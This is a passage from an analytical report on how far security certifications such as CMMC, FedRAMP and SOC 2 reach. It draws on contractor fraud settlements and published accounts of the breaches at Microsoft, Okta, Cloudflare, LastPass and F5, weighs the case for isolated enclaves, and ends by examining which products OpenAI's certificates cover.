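These cases became public because something went wrong and somebody noticed. Companies don't announce that an intruder gave up at an enclave's firewall, and they may not even know that the intruder tried. Without a count of the enclaves that kept intruders out, nobody can calculate how often enclaves fail, or whether contractors that use them do better than contractors that secure all their systems.

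The number of settlements doesn't show how common undeclared systems are either. Arnold & Porter count ten that concern clause 7012 and its 110 requirements, or about one for every 7,500 of the roughly 75,000 companies that the department estimates handle controlled information. Ten bad examples don't show that most contractors are like them, but the low rate doesn't show that the rest are honest and careful, because a case usually needs an insider who understands the rules, has evidence and is willing to sue.

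The intrusions and the settlements are also hard to connect. Public accounts of the intrusions do not show exactly where the companies had drawn their boundaries. The settlements describe missing or inaccurate boundaries, but the government did not allege an actual attack in the ILC and Honeywell cases, and its announcements about Raytheon, MORSECORP and Georgia Tech do not describe one. The settlements do not prove that undocumented systems are easier to break into, though it is reasonable to think so because fewer people look after them.

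The amounts the contractors paid also don't measure the danger. Half of ILC's $13 million was restitution, which repays what the government said it had lost, and the rest came from doubling that figure. Honeywell's restitution was $972,628, a little under half of its total. Restitution in a false-claims case depends more on what the government paid than on how much an intruder could have stolen. Georgia Tech paid the least of the four contractors in the table, although its laboratory was doing sensitive research on cyber defence.

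The False Claims Act also does not address a large part of the boundary problem, because it applies only when a contractor says something false. Suppose a contractor documents a small enclave accurately, secures it properly and reports an honest score. If a hacker then uses an engineer's login stolen from the office email system to take the customer's drawings from the enclave, the contractor has not necessarily made a false claim.

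The Defense Department can best find out how often this happens, because it receives contractors' incident reports and records their CMMC status. It could compare the rate of reported intrusions at companies with outside certificates, companies that assessed themselves and companies with no status, and record for each intrusion whether the intruder started inside the boundary. Companies with better monitoring would detect and report more intrusions, so the raw figures might make the most careful contractors look worst. The department would have to adjust for that, perhaps by comparing how long intruders stayed undetected and whether they reached controlled information.

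## What do breaches of cloud and software companies show about systems outside the certified part?

Cloud and software companies usually publish more about intrusions than defence contractors do, because their customers need to know whether to change passwords or check their own systems for intruders. Six intrusions between 2022 and 2025 have public accounts detailed enough to follow: two at Microsoft, and one each at Okta, Cloudflare, LastPass and F5. All five companies held security certificates for products or services they sold. They published much less about which of their internal systems those certificates covered, so it is often unclear whether an intruder came in through a system that an assessor had examined.

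### Which parts of Microsoft had certificates

Microsoft gets FedRAMP approval for particular versions of its services. When Office 365 was first approved, Birkholz and Kumar, two Microsoft managers, described special versions of its email and document services that only government bodies and federally funded research centres could use. A later Microsoft post, *Understanding Compliance Between Commercial, Government, DoD & Secret Offerings* (2024), states that the FedRAMP listing for Office 365 applies only to the Government Community Cloud (GCC), not to the version that ordinary businesses buy. The more restricted GCC High has its own approval.

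Microsoft publishes the scope for Azure, its general cloud platform, service by service, with footnotes. One footnote limits the approval for Azure Databricks, a data-analysis tool, to certain regions. A customer can use such a list to check whether a product is covered, but not to find out whether an assessor examined Microsoft's office network, employee email or old test accounts.

A listing also shows little about how the assessment went. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP approved GCC High despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security, and that Microsoft had been unable for years to supply the encryption documents that federal reviewers wanted. Lorimer (2026), replying for Microsoft in *Built on Trust*, dismissed "recent flawed reporting" and described a multi-year review that ended in approval in autumn 2024. He said that the approval included plans for fixing the remaining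 problems, as is normal, but he did not directly address the encryption documents. This dispute is about how well reviewers could examine the certified part, while Microsoft's two intrusions raise the question of what happened elsewhere in the company.

### An old test account at Microsoft

In late November 2023, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service began guessing passwords for Microsoft accounts. They got into an old account in a test tenant (a tenant is an organisation's own area within a cloud service) that was not used to serve customers. Microsoft's security team noticed the intrusion in January 2024, and the company announced it a week later, on 19 January (Microsoft, 2024).

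According to a longer technical description by Microsoft, the account did not require a second proof of identity. The hackers tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts to avoid setting off alarms, and sent their attempts through home internet connections that ordinary people also use. They then took over an old test application with elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment. They created their own applications and used the test application to give them permission to open mailboxes.

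The hackers read the email of some senior leaders and of employees in the legal and cybersecurity teams. They seem to have first looked for what Microsoft knew about them. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that they had reached customers' environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. By 8 March, Microsoft (2024) had reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. It still had no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

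Some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency order to US government agencies, required agencies whose emails the hackers had taken to reset any exposed logins and to work out what else the emails contained by 30 April 2024. An agency that had bought the approved government version of every Microsoft product could still have had this problem if one of its employees had emailed a password to Microsoft.

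The test account was almost certainly outside the published scope of any certificate, since the published lists consist of services for customers. Microsoft's rules would have required a second proof of identity for a new test tenant, but nobody had applied them to this one. It is less clear whether the mailboxes were in scope, because Microsoft's employees used Exchange Online, the email service that the company sells. Microsoft said that the hackers had not exploited a flaw in its products. They relied on rights that someone at Microsoft had once given to a test application. Microsoft was a customer of its own service here, and a certificate for a cloud service does not normally cover how each customer sets it up.

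At the valve company, a test program had a key to live drawings, and an old email contained an administrator's password. The hackers at Microsoft followed two similar paths, one after the other.

### Microsoft's missing signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that examined major incidents.

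When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system gives them a token, a small piece of data that proves who they are, signed with a secret key. The email service checks the signature, so anyone who has the key can forge a token for any user whose service accepts that key. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these consumer keys by hand, and stopped that year after the process was linked to a large outage. It had no automated system to replace them and no alert for old keys.

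Hackers opened government mailboxes with a Microsoft consumer key that should not have worked on them. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began publishing the details of its consumer and business keys in one place in 2018. The developers of the email system started using this shared source in 2022 and wrongly assumed that a software library checked which kind of key had signed a token. The key and this mistake together let the hackers open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

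Nobody outside the hackers' own organisation is known to have worked out how they got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft gave what it called the most probable explanation, but admitted that it had no logs showing the theft. By this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory, which accidentally contained the key. Employees then moved the snapshot from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the hackers reached it through an engineer's account.

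Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the board in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board reasonably disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would also have believed it had closed the gap.

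In the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still a looser version of the theory, in which an operational error moved the key from the secure environment to the less protected debugging environment, where the hackers found it. If this is wrong, the weakness could have been inside the secure environment. The board found no evidence that would confirm or rule out the hypothesis.

The hackers were certainly in Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks the year before, and it believes the hackers had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without discovering this. From April to August 2021, the hackers used the engineer's access to look at documents, and were especially interested in identity systems. Microsoft thinks this intrusion is probably connected to the stolen key, mainly because it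 knows of no other intrusion by the same group, but it has no direct evidence. Under CMMC, joining an acquired company's network to an assessed one would call for a new assessment, though an assessor might not have found the compromised device either.

This failure probably extended into the certified part. The State Department had a government licence, so its mailboxes were probably inside an approved service, and that service accepted the forged tokens. The board concluded that the government's security requirements did not consistently include good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. Widening the assessment boundary does little good if the standard omits the relevant control. Other large cloud companies had such controls. Google, for example, had redesigned its identity system so that it could check many credentials against a database of those it had issued, which would expose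 a forgery.

The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older approvals and be able to call in government security experts for a special review in the most serious cases. It also wanted cloud companies to give customers security logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion, and the State Department discovered it only because it paid for a more detailed log and had written its own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi". The Commerce Department did not have the more expensive licence, so it could not look back at what the hackers had done in its mailboxes.

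### Okta's support system

Okta sells identity systems to other companies. Its main service had the usual certificates, including a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and a separate version for the US government had FedRAMP approval. In October 2023, Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, announced in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023) that someone had used a stolen login to read files in the system where Okta's staff handled customers' support requests. Bradbury stressed that this system was separate from the main service, which the intruder had not affected.

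That was true, but it did not protect the customers. Support staff often ask a customer with a problem to send a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a web browser and a website. The recording can include a session token, which keeps a user logged in. Someone who copies the token may be able to act as that user without the password or second proof of identity.

*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that the intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and saw files belonging to 134 customers. The intruder used tokens from those files to hijack sessions at five of the customers, three of which were security companies (1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare). 1Password was the first to report suspicious activity to Okta, according to *Okta breach post mortem reveals weaknesses exploited by attackers* (Vumetric, 2023).

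The stolen login belonged to a service account, an account for a program rather than a person, that could view and change support cases. *Latest Okta Breach* (Pallardy, 2023) reported that Okta traced the theft to an employee who had logged in to a personal Google account on a company laptop. The browser had saved the service account's password to that Google account. Okta thought someone had most likely then broken into the Google account or one of the employee's own devices, but did not establish which.

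Okta first estimated that the breach affected less than 1% of its more than 18,000 customers. In late November it said the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of its support system, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). An outside forensic firm later found no further malicious activity, and Okta made the firm's report available to customers and partners but not to the public.

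It is unclear whether any assessor had examined the support system. Okta's SOC 2 description would probably show this, but it is not public. According to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, customers in its FedRAMP High environment and in a similar environment for the Defense Department used another support system, which the intruder did not reach. This is some evidence that a stricter boundary helped, because their support files were not in the system that the intruder entered. The evidence is not strong, since nobody knows whether the intruder tried to enter the other system.

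### The logins that Cloudflare forgot to change

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that protects and speeds up websites. It had SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS assessments and a FedRAMP approval for its services. When Okta told it about the support breach, Cloudflare replaced a large number of logins that the intruder might have seen. According to its February 2024 report, it missed an access token and three service accounts, which staff had wrongly believed were unused.

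An intruder used these to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and its database of software bugs, starting on 14 November 2023. On 22 November the intruder set up lasting access to the server that ran these tools and reached the system that stores the company's source code. They looked at 120 of nearly 12,000 code repositories and probably copied 76. Many of these concerned how Cloudflare's network and login systems work. The intruder also tried and failed to reach a console server connected to a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use.

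Cloudflare noticed the intruder on 23 November and shut them out the next day. It concluded that the intruder had not reached its worldwide network or customers' data, and the security firm CrowdStrike agreed after its own investigation. Cloudflare credited its access rules, its firewalls and the physical security keys that its employees use to log in. The four forgotten logins worked without such a key because they belonged to programs.

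The entry point was an office tool, and Cloudflare does not publish whether any certificate covered it. The controls on the customer network worked, but the intruder had lasting access for less than two days, so this was not a long test of the separation, and quick detection may have mattered as much as the firewalls. The response also took a lot of work. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 logins, examined nearly 5,000 systems for traces of the intruder, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its network. It also sent the equipment in São Paulo back to the manufacturers, who inspected it and found nothing.

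### A password company and a home computer

LastPass stores people's passwords in encrypted vaults and advertised a SOC 2 report on its service. In August 2022 an intruder compromised a software engineer's company laptop and used it to enter the development environment. According to the company's updates in the following months, the intruder took source code, technical documents and some internal secrets over four days. LastPass reassured customers that the development environment was physically separate from the live service, had no direct connection to it, and held no customer data.

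All of this seems to have been accurate, but the intruder still got to the customers' data. Some of the stolen secrets were encrypted logins for the cloud storage where LastPass kept its backups. Only four engineers had access to the keys that would decrypt them. The intruder used a flaw in a third-party program to break into the home computer of one of the four and install software that recorded keystrokes. After the engineer gave a second proof of identity and typed the master password, the intruder used the recorded password to open the engineer's work vault, which contained the keys to the backups.

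Between August and October 2022, the intruder copied customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with a backup of their vaults. The passwords in the vaults were encrypted, but the website addresses stored with them were not. Britain's data protection regulator fined the company's UK business about £1.2 million in December 2025.

The SOC 2 report would show whether the system description covered the backups. An accountant should have asked about the backups, since the service depends on them. The engineer's home computer was very unlikely to be in scope. Their second authentication factor did not help, because the intruder was already on the machine. Development was separated from the live service, but the separation controlled network traffic, so it did not stop the intruder from taking the secrets out and using them from elsewhere.

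### F5's product development systems

F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment that large organisations put in front of their websites and internal applications to distribute traffic and check logins. Versions of BIG-IP have passed evaluations under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test security products. F5 has separate assessments for its cloud services.

F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that a foreign government's hackers had broken into its network, and announced it on 15 October, after the Justice Department had allowed a delay. The hackers had long-term access to the BIG-IP development environment and to a platform where engineers share knowledge. They took part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet announced or fixed. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 did not explain how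 the hackers got in or moved through the network.

F5 found no sign that the hackers had altered its source code or its process for building and releasing software, and two outside security firms reviewed this and agreed. It also found no evidence that they had entered its cloud services or its systems for customer records and support cases. CISA still ordered government agencies to find their F5 equipment and install updates within days, because hackers who have the source code can look for new flaws in it.

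The intruders at F5 did not need to go from an outside system to a certified one, because the list of unfixed flaws was valuable wherever F5 kept it. A product evaluation tests a particular version of BIG-IP. FedRAMP's 2021 draft rule on weakness information might not have applied, because BIG-IP equipment runs on customers' premises. It is not public whether any of F5's certificates covered the development environment.

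### The six intrusions compared

| Intrusion | Entry point | Route | What the intruder reached | Did certified controls apply at the entry point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Old test account with no second proof of identity | Test application with corporate rights, then mailboxes, then secrets in email | Leaders' email, some source code and internal systems | Almost certainly not |
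| Microsoft, 2023 | Unknown | Stolen key, then forged tokens that the email service wrongly accepted | Mailboxes of 22 organisations and over 500 individuals | Unknown for the theft of the key; probably yes for the government email service |
| Okta, 2023 | Service account for the support system | Customers' diagnostic files, then their session tokens | Files of 134 customers, and sessions at five | Unclear; some government customers had a separate support system |
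| Cloudflare, 2023 | Logins exposed by the Okta breach | Internal wiki and bug database, then source code | Internal documents and code, but not the customer network | Unclear |
| LastPass, 2022 | Engineer's work laptop, then another engineer's home computer | Development secrets, then a captured master password | Backups of customer data and encrypted vaults | Very unlikely for the home computer; unclear for the laptop |
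| F5, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Source code and information about unfixed flaws | Unknown |

In the four cases with a known entry point, the intruder started in a test, support, office or development system, and none of the companies reported that the intruder had broken directly into the service it sold. In three of the four cases, the intruder used a login that belonged to a program, so an assessor has good reason to review the programs' accounts on the certified system and ask when the company last changed each password.

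Intruders more often got from one system to another by using secrets stored in the first than by breaking through the separation between them. At LastPass the secrets were in the development environment, at Okta in support files, and at Microsoft in ordinary email. An assessor who checks only whether a firewall blocks traffic between two systems could correctly find that it does and still miss this route.

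The cases also suggest that it is worth keeping systems separate. Cloudflare lost documents and code but apparently no customer data, even though the intruder started with working logins. Okta's government customers were not affected by the theft from the main support system. Russian hackers got into Microsoft's internal systems, but the company found no evidence that they had reached the ones it runs for customers. However, F5 and Microsoft both lost things that were valuable in themselves and that a boundary drawn around customers' data would have no reason to include.

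Customers should be cautious about what a company says in the first weeks after a breach. Microsoft revised its account twice. Okta first estimated that under 1% of its customers were affected, and later said that nearly all of its support users were. LastPass at first reported an incident that had not involved customer data. Some of these early statements were honest reports of incomplete evidence. But a company that says the affected system is separate from its service is describing the network, and customers also need to know which passwords, tokens and keys were on that system.

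Like the defence cases, these six cannot show how common such intrusions are. They are in the table because the companies or official investigators described them unusually well. The intruders in most of them were foreign governments' hackers, who are more patient than the average criminal. The last column of the table is partly inference, because none of the five companies published its boundary in enough detail to show whether a particular laptop or test account was inside it. Customers with access to the auditors' full reports might be able to settle some of the unclear entries.

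## Does a narrow boundary make an organisation safer?

A narrow boundary usually makes the data inside it safer, because a company can afford to defend a few machines well. It does little for the rest of the company, and how much it protects the data depends on the links that remain between the enclave and everything outside it. Supporters and critics of enclaves could agree on most of this. They differ mainly over what companies would do without enclaves and what other people conclude from an enclave's certificate.

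### The case for enclaves

NIST's SP 800-171 allows a company to apply the 110 requirements only to chosen parts of its systems if it isolates them physically, logically or both. NIST argues that this can give the controlled information adequate security without raising the company's security above what its own business needs. The pump manufacturer's dairy price list, for example, does not need the same protection as its naval drawings. NIST does not claim that isolation makes the company as a whole safer.

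Supporters also argue that a small group of machines is easier to defend. If the pump manufacturer kept its naval drawings where all 300 employees could open them, an intruder could get the drawings by deceiving any one of those employees. With the enclave, the intruder has to deceive one of 40 engineers or three administrators, or find another way in. The company also has fewer accounts to review and fewer alerts to investigate.

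The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits CMMC assessment firms, gave the department's task force a list of the controls that had reduced its own risk most. It put an extra proof of identity first, followed by limits on what each user can reach, which make it harder for an intruder to move between systems. Schellman's *CMMC RFI Response* includes network segmentation in a similar list. Schellman sells assessments and could presumably charge more for a larger scope, so recommending segmentation does not obviously serve its commercial interest.

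Assessors are also scarce. The Cyber AB counts just over 1,100 certified assessors, and each outside Level 2 assessment needs at least three, so there are at most about 370 teams. If all of the roughly 75,000 companies that handle CUI needed an outside assessment every three years, each team would have to complete about 68 a year, or more than one a week. GAO warned in March that granting waivers, the department's fallback, would not solve underlying problems and could undermine the programme if used often. The Cyber AB thinks two assessors would be enough for many small contractors with tightly bounded systems.

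### What an enclave saves

In the 2024 CMMC rule, the US Department of Defense estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, and a larger one about $118,000. Those figures include preparation and the yearly affirmations, but not the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors were already supposed to meet them.

At the House hearing on 18 November, Lyndon Lattie, chief executive of SmartCert, said that his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per person. According to MeriTalk, this covered preparation, the outside assessor and any fixes the company needed to pass. The department's estimate excluded the fixes, so the quote does not show that the estimate was wrong. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, divides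 small contractors' costs in much the same way and describes the fixes as work that companies should already have done.

An enclave saves money mainly on fixing machines, since the company can leave old or awkward ones outside it unchanged. It saves less on documents and policies, which a company needs however few machines it has. The Cyber AB built a dedicated enclave for its own CUI using Microsoft's GCC High, and calls the licences "extremely expensive". It also pays an outside firm to help run its security, and it paid for a practice assessment. The amounts are blacked out in its published letter.

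These fixed costs make an enclave better value for the pump manufacturer, which leaves out 260 of its 300 employees, than for a five-person firm where everyone handles drawings. Universities have a different difficulty. In *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, written on behalf of an association for technology in higher education, Cummings (2026) explains that teaching and several kinds of research often share the same open buildings, and that research teams may span several institutions and countries. If the people and rooms change with every project, it is hard to say which ones an enclave should contain. Cummings adds that managing and documenting compliance often costs universities more than the security measures.

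Companies that sell ready-made enclaves advertise them as a way to take a buyer's own network out of scope. Whether they do depends on how the buyer uses them. The seller can block file transfers on its servers, but it cannot stop the buyer's customers from emailing a drawing to the sales office or a machinist from leaving a printed copy on a bench.

### The links that remain

Critics reply that an assessor examines most closely the part of the company an intruder is least likely to enter first. In the cloud and software breaches with a known entry point, intruders started in test, support, office or development systems and then used secrets they found there.

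Supporters can answer that the enclave did not create those links. On an undivided network, every office computer may have a path to the file server, so an intruder has more routes to try. An intruder with working logins to Cloudflare's internal tools apparently did not compromise its customer network, which suggests that separation can work.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an undivided network would be safer. But a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the company dealt with the links or just moved the drawings to a different server.

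The links also change after the assessment. The Cyber AB, the accreditation body, passed a government assessment of its own enclave. It says that new equipment, cloud services or software can accidentally alter the assessed boundary or open "unmonitored entry points for CUI" unless the company strictly controls changes. If the Cyber AB finds this difficult, ordinary contractors probably do too.

The current rules may even discourage a company from removing a link. Giving the pump manufacturer's enclave a separate identity system would close one of the most dangerous routes from the office, but it might also count as a significant change and require a complete new assessment. The Cyber AB calls this requirement an "acute disincentive" to improving security and proposes "delta" assessments, in which an outside firm would check only what had changed. That seems a sensible reform, provided the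 firm also checks whether the change affects anything else.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the links between systems matter. Suppose a company keeps its drawings on an ordinary network. Over several years, there is a 20% chance that an intruder breaks directly into the machines that hold them. There is also a 50% chance that an intruder enters some other system and, if that happens, a 30% chance that the intruder reaches the drawings from there.

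The indirect route therefore has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of succeeding. If the two routes are independent, the chance that the drawings stay safe is 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%, so the combined risk is 32%.

The company now builds an enclave that cuts the chance of a direct break-in to 5%. The combined risk falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.85), or about 19%. If the company also cuts the chance of onward movement to 5%, the risk falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.975), or about 7%.

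| Situation | Direct break-in | Entry outside | Onward movement | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 20% | 50% | 30% | 32% |
| Enclave | 5% | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| Enclave with fewer links | 5% | 50% | 5% | 7% |
| Enclave, with more intruders trying the other systems | 5% | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| Similar spending spread over the whole network | 15% | 40% | 20% | 22% |

The enclave alone removes about two fifths of the risk. After that, the company gains little by strengthening the enclave's own machines, since even perfectly secure ones would leave the 15% risk from the indirect route. Cutting onward movement, the critics' priority, isn't enough by itself either. It would leave a risk of 22% if the company didn't also strengthen the machines that hold the drawings.

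The calculation assumes that success on one route is independent of success on the other, which could easily be false. A company that neglects its file server probably neglects its office computers too, and one stolen password may work on both. The successes would then overlap, and the combined risk on the ordinary network would be below 32%. In the extreme case, where the indirect route succeeds only when the direct one would too, the risk is 20%. The enclave may then reduce it only to 15%, because most of the intruders it stops on the direct route could still get in by the indirect one.

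Intruders who cannot break into the enclave may also spend more time on the company's email or suppliers. If this raises their chance of getting in outside the enclave from 50% to 70%, the risk with the enclave is 25%, and the company loses nearly half of the enclave's benefit.

Supporters and critics mainly disagree about the last row of the table. That row shows a company spending a similar amount on modest improvements everywhere, which is assumed to leave it slightly worse off than with an enclave. But if that spending cut the three chances to 12%, 40% and 15%, the risk would be 17%, which is lower than with an enclave whose links are left alone. Nobody has published the figures that would settle this for real companies.

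A penetration test, in which a hired expert tries to break in, could give one company some evidence about its own links. Contractors often skip such tests to save money, so the Cyber AB wants the department to provide affordable testers, perhaps through a list of vetted firms with shared or controlled prices. The Cyber AB describes testing against external threats, but for a company with an enclave, the test would be more useful if the tester started with control of an ordinary office laptop and tried to reach the drawings. PCI DSS already requires something close to this of businesses that rely on separation.

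### Protecting the data or the business

The calculation counts only the loss of the drawings. According to the Cyber AB, credential theft, phishing, impersonation and fraudulent money transfers dominate contractors' incident reports. The finance staff who would receive a fake invoice normally work outside the enclave, where CMMC Level 2 does not require the extra proof of identity that the Cyber AB recommends most strongly.

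Production is exposed too. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, complained that CMMC does not even mention how to make a manufacturing line resilient (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Her complaint is slightly unfair, since the scoping rules do name industrial control systems, but at Level 2 the assessor only reads about them in the security plan.

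Supporters can fairly say that CMMC exists to protect the government's information and a company's money is its own concern. The argument is weaker for production, because the department needs the parts the company makes. The Cyber AB suggests adding security requirements for factory equipment to Level 2 where they apply. This would make the certificate more useful to the department but bring back some of the cost that enclaves avoid.

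### How buyers read the certificate

A second complaint is that buyers take an enclave's certificate to cover the whole company. The Cyber AB encourages this a little by writing that certificates "instill trust and confidence" in the industry's improving security, although assessors check only the systems inside each boundary. Among contractors in the Redspin survey who valued Level 2 beyond contract eligibility, 58.3% mentioned an improved security posture, according to MeriTalk. However, Redspin didn't survey their customers, so the results can't show that customers misunderstand the certificates.

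The certificate is less likely to mislead the department, because bidders must identify the assessed systems they will use, but an insurer or a commercial customer may see only a press release. The obvious remedy is to publish a short description of what each certificate covers, as FedRAMP does for cloud services. A list of sites and services would not help an intruder much, and companies could keep their network diagrams private.

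Misreading could become more serious if the department accepts other certificates as partial credit. The Cyber AB proposes this for certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001, to avoid paying twice to test the same controls. Its related suggestion about cloud suppliers mentions SOC 2 reports "with appropriate scoping". That condition is essential for any such credit, because an ISO certificate for a company's sales office is no evidence about an enclave in its factory.

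### Choosing a scope in order to pass

The people who draw a boundary often know which machines would fail the assessment. Suppose a company's order database runs on an old server that can no longer receive security updates. If the server holds no CUI and is separate from the systems that do, the company may leave it out. The rule allows this even if the company's reason is that the server would fail.

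Supporters can reply that wanting to pass the assessment gives a company a reason to move drawings off the old server and onto one it can secure. This works if the company moves the drawings, but not if it only changes the diagram of what the assessment covers.

An outside assessor can catch some false diagrams, but those assessments are suspended, so the department depends more on the contractor's honesty. The Cyber AB admits that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor", and points out that technical staff may be reluctant to report problems that their managers could blame on them. The same reluctance could affect where staff draw the boundary.

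The False Claims Act, under which ILC paid $13 million, gives companies a reason to be accurate. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has failed despite the Act. It has an interest in that argument because it accredits the firms that would replace self-assessment, but some of the settled cases did involve badly wrong scores. Choosing a convenient boundary is also not a false claim if the company describes it truthfully.

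Cummings reports that universities, by contrast, want a "safe harbor", a legal protection for organisations that followed published guidance in good faith and documented reasonable care. He argues that without it, greater reliance on self-assessment would expose even diligent universities to lawsuits. The department could improve boundaries by offering this protection only to organisations that had recorded why they left connected systems out.

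### Shared workspaces

Several participants in the reform debate want small suppliers to stop building their own enclaves. At the November hearing, Lattie and Dave Dimlich, president of the computer reseller SD3IT, proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive information. In August, the Cyber AB suggested that the government or a large contractor provide a similar environment. It sees shared environments and grants or tax credits as the only likely ways to cut compliance costs significantly, though it says neither is its area of expertise.

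A shared workspace would suit a supplier that only needs to read drawings and quote a price. Allison Giddens, the machining firm's co-owner, said it could reduce how much information companies keep after bidding. But a supplier that wins the work still needs printed drawings on the shop floor, so it would keep controlled information on its own premises.

The workspace would also put many companies' drawings in one place. Suppose each of 100 suppliers has an enclave with the 19% risk from the example, so that about 19 of them lose their drawings. If all 100 moved to a workspace with a 2% chance of a break-in, the expected number would fall to two, but a successful intruder might take all 100 suppliers' drawings at once. The workspace's operator would have to keep suppliers' files separate, so that a break-in at one supplier did not expose the rest.

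The workspace would be much like the remote desktops at the pump manufacturer, except that the enclave would be in someone else's building. It would probably be safer than an enclave that a five-person firm struggles to maintain, but suppliers would still have to keep their laptops secure.

### Clearer marking

The other main proposal is to reduce the amount of information that needs an enclave. Davies had committed in July to publishing the task force's report, according to DefenseScoop. Lattie told the hearing that the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. He was arguing for the same change, but his summary is consistent with what the department had already said. In a post that Harper describes, Davies's office acknowledged that "inconsistent" marking caused friction. It listed recommendations for mandatory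 marking by government programme offices, standard guidance on common types of data, and portion marking (labelling each part of a document separately).

Clearer labels would let a contractor build a smaller enclave. If a customer marked only a tenth of the pump manufacturer's documents as CUI, perhaps ten engineers would need remote desktops instead of 40. The company would save money, and an intruder would have fewer laptops through which to see the drawings.

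Portion marking would help less with engineering drawings, which Giddens said nobody can neatly divide. She asked for accurate marking at the source and a way for subcontractors to ask the government questions directly and get answers by a fixed deadline. Cummings wants better training for the officials who write contracts, so that they leave CUI clauses out of work that isn't expected to involve CUI.

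Large contractors would also have to change their practices. According to CSIS, they and the government have increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work does not currently require CUI. CSIS also points to uncertainty about whether a subcontractor might receive CUI later, and labelling today's documents accurately would not remove that uncertainty.

Less marking also leaves more information outside the enclave, where an intruder can reach it more easily. Many of those documents will be harmless, but some may be revealing in combination, as officials thought the Navy contractor's stolen files were. An official who marks each page separately would also have to consider what an intruder could learn from all the unmarked pages together.

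## Which systems of a frontier AI developer do its certificates cover?

The certificates that frontier AI developers advertise mostly cover the products they sell to businesses and governments. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both describe the scope of their certificates mainly as lists of products. In those descriptions, neither company names the computers that train its models, the places where it stores copies of those models, its research code, or the systems on which it tests new models. An assessor may have examined some of these systems and code, but an outsider can't tell.

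### OpenAI's list of products

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated on 28 July, is a table showing which reports and certificates cover each of ten products. Eight are for businesses, schools and software developers, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming assistant Codex, and the API Platform, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. Six of the eight have a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certificates under ISO/IEC 27001 and its privacy extension, ISO/IEC 27701. ChatGPT Business and Presence, a service for running voice and chat agents, have two of the three. The table doesn't include the ordinary ChatGPT that individuals use.

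OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the scope differently. Its text lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu under the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but its table also marks Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for teachers and hospitals as covered. OpenAI may regard these as variants of the three named services. A hospital would do better to read the certificate itself, which OpenAI makes public.

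According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, and only customers with an account can read it. The report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not the fifth SOC 2 topic, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

OpenAI is more precise about payment cards. It claims PCI DSS compliance only "for the components of ChatGPT that support delegated payment processing", which excludes the rest of ChatGPT. It is less careful about its entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. OpenAI writes that the registry "evaluated" its business products, but the badge on the same web page reads "Level One Self-Assessment".

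The two remaining products in the table are government versions. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform had reached FedRAMP Moderate through the 20x route. The FedRAMP Marketplace entry that OpenAI links to dates the certification to 9 January and lists a Class C service from the 20x pilot. The certificate covers separate versions of both products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* states that these have fewer features than the commercial ones and that an agency's software must send its requests to a dedicated government address. An agency that sends them to the ordinary address is using OpenAI's models outside the certified service.

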